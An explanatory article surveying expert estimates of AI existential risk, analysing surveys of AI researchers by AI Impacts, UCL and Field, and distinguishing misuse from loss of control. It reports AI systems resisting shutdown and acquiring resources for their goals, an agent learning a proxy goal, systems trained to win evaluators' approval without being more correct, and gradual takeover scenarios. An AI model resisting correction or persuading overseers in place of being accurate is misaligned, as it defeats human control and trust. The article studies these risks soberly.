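# Could advanced AI destroy humanity? What experts think, and how far the outcome depends on human ethical choices

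## What it would mean for AI to destroy humanity, and what counts as an ethical choice

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems kill every human being or permanently take control of the future from people. The worry is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with more than 100 expert advisers. Progress in AI has since revived it. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic, a leading AI company, said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within a decade, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Other researchers find such an outcome implausible, and estimates of its probability cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%.

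Two claims are in dispute. The risk claim is that advanced AI could kill all people or permanently take control from them. The dependence claim is that whether this happens depends on people's ethical choices about AI, and not only on technical limits. Someone might accept the first claim and reject the second because they think somebody is bound to build a machine far cleverer than humans and nobody could control it.

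### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

Human extinction means the death of every human being. Vermeer, who works at the American research organisation RAND, points out in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A team of three at RAND tried to describe in detail how an AI could cause extinction. They judged that even an AI able to launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. They were more worried about a combination of engineered pathogens. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible.

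Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but lose control over their future for good. This could happen without any obvious disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a future in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but have no real influence over the direction of civilisation and no realistic way of regaining it. People might reach that point by handing over decisions one at a time to systems that make them better, with each handover sensible at the time. Whether a future counts as disempowerment is partly a value judgement, because it depends on which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. If AI systems ran the economy well and human voters decided little of consequence, people could disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

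A catastrophe is a very large harm short of extinction, but authors set very different thresholds for it. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites one definition that starts at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage and another that starts at 10% of the world's population, roughly eighty times as many people. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also set the threshold at about a tenth of humanity, but they count people affected, not only people killed, and limit the term to harms from which the world can eventually recover.

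The term "existential risk", or x-risk, is too ambiguous to help much. Grey and Segerie use it for anything from which humanity could never recover its full potential, including a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI.

An expert's answer depends heavily on which outcome the question names and by what date. Suppose a researcher thinks that, by 2100, there is a 4% chance that AI kills everyone, a 6% chance that people survive but lose control for good, and a 20% chance of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity but from which the survivors recover. She expects the most dangerous systems to arrive late, so she puts the chance of extinction by 2040 at only 1%. If asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, she would say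 10%. If asked about a catastrophe or anything worse by 2100, she would say 30%. A journalist could accurately quote the 1% figure to present her as a sceptic or the 30% figure to present her as an alarmist, even though her views hadn't changed.

Real estimates often lack one of the two details. One that has both comes from Anthropic's head of alignment science, who wrote on X in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post to criticise it, but a few lines later restates the estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030, six years before that decade ends.

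### Misuse and loss of control

According to Scribner, experts generally fear that people could cause a disaster by turning powerful AI into a weapon or by losing control of it.

Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause harm, even though the system may work exactly as its makers designed it. The usual example is a biological weapon. Making one has so far taken a team with rare skills, but Grey and Segerie argue that AI could change this, so that a single determined person might manage it. People with the motive are rare, but they exist. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to kill everyone except its own members, tried to weaponise anthrax and carried out attacks with nerve agent. Governments and companies could misuse AI too. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario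 in which a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and withholds the vaccine to use in bargaining. The bargaining fails and most people die. Still, misuse seems more likely to cause a catastrophe than extinction, since few attackers want to die along with their victims.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues say it would require three things: systems capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use that capability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity, for example through access to computing infrastructure or permission to move money. The tendency needn't involve hatred, or even consciousness. Whatever goal a system is built to pursue, it may do better if it keeps running and acquires more resources, so resisting shutdown can become useful. Sienicki and Sienicki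 stress, however, that not every capable system must behave this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts as loss of control cases where people deliberately release a highly independent system, and cases where AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Critch and Tsimerman imagine a gradual loss of control in which machines dominate the economy, solar panels pay better than crops, and most of the remaining humans starve even though no one meant to kill them.

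### What a p(doom) is, and how to average several

People in the field often summarize their view as a p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. The number measures strength of belief, so a researcher with a p(doom) of 10% is about as confident of disaster as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten.

Some estimates of extinction risk rest on a historical record. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that researchers have used our genus's long survival to put the chance of extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000 per year. No such record exists for advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, recently gave a figure of 10 to 20% and, as Scribner reports, said of people who offer such figures, "They're just giving you their gut feeling." Shendruk objects that a percentage lends scientific authority to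 a guess. That is a fair complaint about how people read these numbers, but a weaker argument against stating them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both agree that "AI might kill us," and giving numbers at least makes their disagreement clear. The philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of extinction from AI over the coming century at one in ten, presents such estimates only as a guide to the right order of magnitude, which seems about as much as we can infer from them.

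One extreme estimate can change the mean of a group's answers a lot without changing the median. Suppose five experts answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 80%. The median, which is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, is 5%. The mean, which is the total divided by the number of answers, is 19.2%, and most of that comes from the expert who said 80%. If that expert had said 30% instead, the mean would drop to 9.2% and the median would still be 5%.

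Both figures are valid. The median better reflects what a typical member of the group thinks. The mean, 19.2%, is the estimate someone should reach if they had no idea which of the five to trust and weighted them equally. A third summary is the share of people above some threshold. Here, two of the five, or 40%, gave at least a one-in-ten chance. Large surveys of AI researchers also produce many low answers and a few very high ones, so it is worth checking which summary a headline has used.

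### Technical questions and ethical ones

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Whether anyone can do this reliably for very capable systems is a technical question that experiments can help answer. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach the spot rather than the coin, and nobody could have known this during training because both goals led to the same behavior. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct.

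If researchers solved alignment completely, an AI system would do what somebody intended, whether that person was a doctor or a terrorist. People would still have to decide whether to build it, how much risk to accept, who should benefit, and who gets to make these decisions. In the claim that the outcome depends on human ethical choices, a choice counts as ethical when the people making it could agree on every relevant fact and still disagree about what to do.

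In a hypothetical case, every engineer at a company agrees that its next system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone and a good chance of curing several major diseases. Gowers notes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% saves more than eight million lives in expectation (the number of people alive times the change in probability). By the same calculation, launching the system would kill more than eight million people in expectation. One director might vote to launch because the cures would save more lives than that. Another might hold that no company may risk the lives of people who never agreed to it. Better measurements wouldn't settle their disagreement. The company would still be making a choice if it launched on schedule without anyone raising the issue.

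Most real decisions involve both technical and ethical questions. Bengio and colleagues give the example of governments deciding whether to allow AI systems into critical settings such as energy grids. Keeping them out means giving up some of the benefits, while letting them in adds risk if the safeguards prove poor. Estimating that risk is a technical question, and deciding whether the benefits justify it is an ethical one.

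ÓhÉigeartaigh also reports an argument about fairness, that countries all over the world bear the risks of advanced AI while a small group of richer ones produces them. Critch and Tsimerman observe that any means of preventing extinction requires somebody to hold the power to prevent it, but they leave open the political question of who that should be. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites scholars who warn that stakes this high could be used to justify authoritarian government or pre-emptive military action.

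### Who counts as an expert

Nobody is an expert on human extinction the way a surgeon is an expert on appendicitis, because there are no past cases to learn from. Experts know only parts of the problem. Bengio and colleagues trace disagreement about loss of control to three sources: what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and how people will deploy it. Different professions have knowledge of each of these.

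AI researchers build and study the systems, so they are best placed to judge what future systems will be able to do, though most have no training in forecasting. Safety specialists know most about how systems misbehave and how to prevent it. Many of them presumably chose the work because they were already worried, which makes a high average risk estimate among them harder to interpret. How people will deploy AI depends on companies, governments and rivalries between states. Economists, historians and political scientists know most about these, but may know little about how a model works. Philosophers and other scholars of ethics study the questions of risk, fairness and authority that facts leave open.

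Trained forecasters are generalists whose probabilities on past questions have tended to match what happened. But those questions usually resolve within months or a few years, and no one can build a track record of predicting extinction.

These groups are not sharply separated. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced a move into AI safety. Gowers then joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute, but said that he was not doing so because of any expertise. In any case, professionals have less authority on the ethical questions. A philosopher can show that an argument fails, and an engineer can say how likely a safeguard is to break, but neither skill gives them a special right to decide how much risk eight billion other people should run.

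## What large questionnaires of AI researchers found

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of the technology since 2016. Its surveys are the source of the often-cited figure that the typical AI researcher sees about a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, and the 2023 survey, which had 2,778.

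Their paper came out in a journal in October 2025, but researchers gave the latest answers in October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but doesn't seem to have published the results. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for researchers' views. That study asked 241 language models one of AI Impacts' questions. The models' answers probably reflect published polls of experts, so they add little new evidence.

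### How AI Impacts chose and questioned people

AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who published in the previous year at certain leading venues, rather than judging for itself who is an expert. In 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to around 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered payment, typically $50, so that people with no special interest in the subject would also take part. About 17% of those invited took the survey in 2022, and 15% in 2023.

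To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person only some of the questions. When a question had several versions, it assigned them at random. Random assignment makes it possible to detect framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by a question's wording or format. Two large groups chosen at random should hold nearly the same opinions, so if one version gets clearly higher numbers than another, the wording is probably responsible.

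Only about a quarter of respondents answered a question about extinction within 100 years, because the others were randomly assigned a different version. This led to the mistaken impression that the others had skipped it. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a long reply to critics of the surveys, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, on average.

### Three questions about extinction

Near the end of the 2023 survey, each respondent got one of three questions about the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

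| Version | Wording before or after the outcome | People who answered | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI cause | "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing ..." | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "... human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing ..." | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Any AI cause, with a time limit | "... within the next 100 years?" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

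Grace and colleagues describe the last column in one place as the share of people who answered above 10% and in another as the share who answered 10% or more. The second description must be right, because if 51% of people had answered above 10% on the loss-of-control question, the median would also have been above 10%, and it wasn't.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% for the any-cause question. A minority of very high answers pulled the mean to more than three times the median, so headlines of 16% and 5% could both come from the same 1,321 people.

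The questions ask about extinction and disempowerment together. AI Impacts did this deliberately, because it wanted to know about any outcome that would effectively end humanity, even if some people were still alive. As a result, nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying. AI Impacts admits that this share may be low, since some respondents commented on dangers other than extinction, and that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

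### Why a narrower question drew a higher answer

The median answer to the loss-of-control question was twice the median answer to the any-cause question, which is odd because the any-cause question is broader. It covers extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, but also extinction that AI advances cause in other ways, such as by helping someone design a virus. Its answers should therefore be at least as high. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent, but the two medians can't both reflect what researchers as a whole believe.

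The gap between the two questions looks much smaller when measured by the share of people who answered 10% or more, which was 47% on the any-cause question and 51% on the loss-of-control question. That difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%. On the any-cause question, at most 3% of people can have chosen a number between 5% and 10%, since the median was 5%. People evidently prefer round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% until half of the group has reached 10%, and then it jumps.

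Even if the wording made no difference, two random groups of these sizes would differ by four points or more about one time in ten, so chance could explain the result. But the medians in 2022 were also 5% for any cause and 10% for loss of control, in much smaller groups of 149 and 162 people, which suggests that the wording has some effect. Perhaps naming a particular cause makes the disaster easier to picture, so people judge it more likely.

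These surveys are too imprecise to distinguish 5% from 10%. They don't show that researchers consider loss of control twice as dangerous as AI in general, which would make no sense because the overall risk includes loss of control. Nor would a median of 10% in a future survey show that concern had doubled. AI Impacts concludes only that the typical respondent must put the overall risk at 5% or more, because the median was at least 5% whether the question covered any cause, one cause or one century.

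Framing had much larger effects on questions about dates. AI Impacts asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be possible, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It gave half of the respondents three probabilities, including 50%, and asked when HLMI would reach each one. They put the 50% point 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for particular years, and their answers implied 34 years. AI Impacts also asked some people about the full automation of all occupations, which ought to be nearly the same event, since jobs consist of tasks. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116. Part of that gap could have other causes. For example, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Still, if a change of wording can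 move a forecast by decades, the same people's estimates of extinction risk deserve some caution.

### Hope and fear in the same people

All respondents were also asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." In 2023 the median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 58% of respondents gave it at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. Senior and junior researchers gave similar answers.

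Grace and colleagues note that these answers are close to those on the extinction questions, and infer that most respondents who imagined an extremely bad outcome probably had extinction or disempowerment in mind. The medians fit that reading better than the means do. Answers to the long-run question should be higher, because "extremely bad" could include disasters short of extinction and the question assumes that very powerful AI will arrive. Yet its mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% when people gave a single probability of extinction or disempowerment from any AI cause. The format may explain this, since respondents who must divide 100 points among five outcomes can raise the figure for disaster only by lowering another, which could discourage very high answers. This is a second sign that the wording can change the numbers by a factor of about two.

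Respondents were often both hopeful and afraid. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Of all respondents, 64% thought both extremes were possible. It is therefore misleading to divide AI researchers into those who expect paradise and those who expect doom, though some do fit one of these groups.

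Opinion had shifted a little since the earlier rounds. The median for "extremely bad" has been 5% every time, but the median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" dropped from 14% to 9%, even though researchers brought forward their forecast for HLMI by 13 years over the same period. But the drop might not be a real change of mind. Only 73% of the people who started the 2022 survey finished it, compared with 95% in 2023, and those who finished in 2022 may have been more worried than those who dropped out.

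None of these questions specified what companies and governments would do, so a researcher who answers 5% has made some guess about that, and the surveys did not record it. Someone who thinks the technology is very dangerous but expects governments to step in could give the same answer as someone who thinks it is fairly safe but expects nobody to take precautions. Other questions in the survey are more useful for judging the claim that the outcome depends on human choices.

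One of these asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The scenarios that most often drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern all involve people using AI badly or sharing its benefits unfairly:

- the spread of false information, such as deepfakes (86%)
- the manipulation of public opinion on a large scale (79%)
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
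- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%)
- AI worsening economic inequality by benefiting certain people disproportionately (71%)

A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals was not among the top five concerns. Similarly, of eleven traits AI Impacts asked about, respondents thought taking actions to gain power was the least likely to appear in at least some leading AI systems by 2043. The answers about concern don't show whether a scenario worried respondents because it was likely or because it would be terrible, so they aren't evidence that researchers think misuse is more likely than loss of control to cause extinction. They do suggest that most respondents think the danger from AI comes at least partly from other people.

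Researchers were divided about how fast AI should advance. AI Impacts asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress (30% "somewhat" and 5% "much"), 27% chose the current speed, and 39% chose faster progress (23% "somewhat" and 16% "much"). Rounding brings the total to 101%. The split probably reflects both factual disagreements, such as whether a slower pace would give people time to make AI safer, and ethical ones, such as how long the sick should wait for a cure. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so someone who chose "slower" might well oppose a slowdown by their own company or country alone.

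There was more agreement about safety research, meaning work intended mainly to reduce the risks of AI rather than make it more capable. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give it a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. A majority also saw an important problem in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI might do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on this problem now than on other problems in AI. Even so, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

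### Other surveys of researchers

Of the surveys that Grace and colleagues compare with their own, the most similar is by Zhang and colleagues. In 2019, they asked researchers from the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2022 about the same five long-run effects of HLMI. Of the 2,652 people they contacted, 524 responded. The median probability was 20% for "extremely good" and 2% for "extremely bad", compared with 5% for "extremely bad" in every AI Impacts survey. Nobody has clearly explained this difference, but a median can jump a lot when people answer in round numbers, so the two groups may have quite similar views.

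In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in computational linguistics, the study of how computers process language. They asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war." Of the 327 people who took part, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. The question covers more than extinction, since a nuclear war could leave many survivors, but it seems to exclude disasters that people use AI to cause on purpose. The 36% is therefore not a measure of how many believe in a serious risk of extinction. Respondents may also have understood "plausible" differently, so two researchers who both put the chance at 3% could give opposite answers. Only about 5% of the target group took part.

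A 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors asked how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end." About 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic, and 17% were somewhat or extremely pessimistic. The share of optimists was close to the 68% of AI Impacts' respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But without the question about extremely bad outcomes, readers could easily have mistaken the professors' optimism for a belief that AI is safe.

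In a new survey reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

### Leading questions and interested sponsors

Critics have attacked the AI Impacts surveys on several grounds. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the wording, arguing that asking people for the probability of "extinction" promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Someone who had never considered extinction might assume its probability must be above 0% because researchers are asking about it.

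AI Impacts replies that it tested its questions by having people explain aloud how they understood them, and that it used several versions to see whether the wording mattered. The median answer to each version was either 5% or 10%. AI Impacts also says that extinction does not dominate the survey, and that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction.

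This shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular phrase. But every version mentioned extinction, so comparing them can't show what researchers would have said if nobody had brought it up. Finding that out would require an open question about what worries them.

A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which both the paper and the *FAQ* discuss, raises a more serious challenge. It asked college graduates to estimate the probability that AI would cause an existential disaster. Some participants first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X." Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of the other participants. If AI researchers are like these graduates, an answer of 5% might express only a vague sense that something is unlikely but not impossible, and the same researchers could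 give a tiny fraction of 1% in a different format.

AI Impacts doubts this. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to give a whole number would presumably write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave answers well above 10%, and they are unlikely all to have meant something minuscule. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave similar or somewhat higher answers. These are good reasons to reject the extreme version of the worry, but they don't rule out a smaller effect, such as people writing 5% when on reflection they would have said 1%. An obvious way to find out would be to try the lightning format on AI researchers.

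Scientific American also raises the survey's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do as much good as possible and has grown more concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both have ties to the movement, funded the survey. Critics of the movement argue that its interest in speculative disasters distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and privacy violations.

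In its reply, AI Impacts calls the source of funding a reasonable concern in general, but says that it has found money for this kind of work easily and has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to the respondents. AI Impacts argues that it would be strange to spend around $100,000 on reducing bias if the funding then obliged it to create bias. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that somebody deliberately distorted the results, but a weaker one to the possibility that people who worry about extinction choose to ask about it, and that everyone then discusses those answers rather than the 71% who were concerned about inequality. Outsiders can at least check the work, because AI Impacts has published the questions and the anonymised answers.

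### Who replies, and how much they have thought

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take the survey. If people who worry about AI are more likely to answer, the results will overstate how worried researchers are. Self-selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put nearly the same question to people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard. Their mean answer before the talk was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. Some of the difference may have other causes, since the event took place more than two years later and the question was slightly different.

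AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that its own sample is much better:

- The response rate is normal for a survey of this size. For one with more than 20,000 invitations, an analysis of 199 surveys would predict about 10%. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, had a response rate of 4%, by AI Impacts' account.
- The invitation did not mention risk. People could look at up to three pages of questions before answering any, and only the third page mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering.
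- Almost nobody dropped out later. Even if the 5% who quit, and another 5% who skipped the extinction question, had all been the least worried people in the sample, the median would still have been 5%.
- Only about 10% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs, so safety specialists can't have been more than a small part of the sample.

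Some groups were less likely to respond to the surveys than others. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average researcher, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But women made up only around a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate would have made the results look too reassuring. A few people also declined because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts asked those who declined for their reasons, and two of the twelve who answered mentioned fears about the effects of such research, such as drawing attention away from "systemic problems."

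The best evidence in AI Impacts' favour comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which at most meant that "It has come up in conversation a few times." Their median estimate for the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, and they seem unlikely to have taken the survey to spread alarm.

Even so, the exact median is less certain than this suggests. On the long-run question, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. If the share among researchers who never replied were 48%, fewer than half of everyone contacted would give 5% or more, and the true median would be below 5%. A ten-point gap between people who answer a survey and people who ignore it would not be surprising, and AI Impacts' checks could easily miss it because they mostly compare one group of respondents with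 another.

The 58% amounts to almost 1,600 people, all of whom had recently published at a leading AI venue. Even if every researcher who didn't respond thought the risk was zero, the survey would still show that some people who work in AI take the danger seriously. Showing this is the first reason AI Impacts gives for running the survey.

The finding about people who had hardly considered the subject helps to answer the charge that worried people are overrepresented, but it also supports the charge that the numbers reflect very little thought. Respondents spend about fifteen minutes on the whole survey. If someone has discussed superhuman AI in only a few conversations, their 5% is closer to a first reaction than to a considered judgment, even if they are excellent at designing neural networks. Grace and colleagues accept much of this. Their respondents disagree so widely that most of them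 must be far from the truth on many questions. An average can still be accurate when the individual guesses are poor, but only if the errors don't all lean the same way, and nobody can check whether that is true of the estimates for extinction.

AI Impacts defends its surveys mainly by arguing that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to regulate a technology or speed it up is already guessing how dangerous it is, usually without stating a probability. AI Impacts argues that the rough guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. It also thinks the right response is usually to study the dangers urgently and in more depth, rather than to act on the exact numbers.

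## Open questions, interviews and surveys of particular groups

An open question can show what worries AI researchers without suggesting extinction to them. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues report that only about 3% of those who answered named existential risk.

O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had written AI papers shared on a website where scientists post work before peer review. This group is wider than the one AI Impacts surveyed because it includes engineers who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study its effects. The team offered no payment. It analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries, and 77% of the respondents worked at universities or other research organisations. The team gives a response rate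 of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts gives a rate of 4%, which matches the number of responses analysed.

### What worries researchers most

The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand because text-sorting software proved unhelpful. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories, and the team settled on 51 after discussion. Each answer could go into up to three categories. Karanam, who did most of this work, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

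The leading worries were malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk ranked sixteenth (3.4%), behind the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%) and hype about it (5.1%).

The figure for existential risk is low partly because the team divided the answers into narrow categories. It separately counted alignment and control (4.0%), the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One answer about safety was "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Adding these four categories to existential risk gives at most 12%, slightly more than malicious use. But a fair comparison would also merge the categories about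 how people use AI. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so these worries would still be well ahead.

Some of those worries might also involve a disaster. Karanam notes that few respondents described the misuse they had in mind. Someone who wrote about "bad actors" could have meant fraud or an engineered virus.

O'Donovan and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask researchers for the probability of extinction. They argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The complaint about special knowledge is reasonable, given how much a change of wording can move the answers. The complaint about hidden uncertainty is less fair to AI Impacts, which published the spread of answers and let people divide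 their probability among good and bad outcomes. Making room for other ways of thinking is the best argument for an open question, although the answers to one can't show how likely anyone thinks a disaster is.

The UCL team also goes beyond its evidence when it infers from the answers that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. Expecting AGI did not usually mean worrying most about existential risk or alignment. Only 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable did so, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

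### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

The UCL figure of 3% is the share of people who named existential risk, while AI Impacts' 5% is the median probability that respondents gave. A researcher might believe there is a 5% chance that AI eventually wipes out or disempowers humanity, and be almost certain that deepfakes will damage the next election. If asked for her greatest worry, she could easily write "deepfakes". If all researchers were like her, 0% would name existential risk in the UCL survey, and AI Impacts' median would still be 5%.

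Her answers are still somewhat puzzling. A 1% chance that everyone dies means about 80 million expected deaths, and it is hard to see how deepfakes could do that much harm. So if researchers ranked their worries by expected harm, most of those who gave extinction at least a 1% chance would probably have named it first. Either they don't rank them this way, or they don't take their own probabilities very seriously.

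The first explanation is plausible, because people often worry about what is already happening or what they might be able to change. A father may spend more time worrying about his daughter's exams than about a car hitting her, though he knows which would be worse. Experts' top concerns can also differ from their ratings of severity. In a panel of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth out of 24 risks as a top concern but twentieth for severity, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The second explanation may also be partly true, especially for respondents who had hardly thought about extinction before AI Impacts asked them.

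The UCL result therefore doesn't show that researchers consider extinction very unlikely, and AI Impacts' median doesn't show that they want governments to deal with extinction first. The open answers are more useful as evidence about where researchers think trouble will come from. Many of the worries concern human conduct, including the concentration of power (3.9%), the pursuit of profit (3.2%) and irresponsible developers and users (3.0%). About two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. Both findings fit the claim that the outcome depends on human choices, although hardly any of these respondents were writing about the end of humanity.

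### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed experts to find out which beliefs lie behind their disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies (about 10%). Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's professional contacts, and safety researchers from a fellowship Field took part in. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

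The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field took from common objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that talk of catastrophic risk is generally overblown. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to think that a sufficiently advanced system will develop a drive to preserve itself and gain control.

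Field calls these distinct worldviews, which may be too strong. The evidence is that people who agreed with one statement were more likely to agree with certain others, which doesn't establish that there are two camps with nobody in between. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, since someone can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to guard against it.

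The study's abstract gives the 77% as 78%. Agreeing with the statement is a judgment about what researchers ought to do, and only indirectly a forecast. The statement gives no threshold for "catastrophic" and doesn't mention probability, so a researcher who put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand might still agree, because the stakes are so high or because thinking about such risks is part of the job. Support for the statement was broad. Academics on their own agreed with it just as strongly as the whole sample did, so the few safety researchers can't explain the result.

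Field also asked how well people knew terms from safety research, including instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. An AI system built to cure malaria and another built to maximise a company's profits might both try to acquire computing power and avoid shutdown, because this would help each of them succeed. The idea is central to most arguments that people could lose control of AI.

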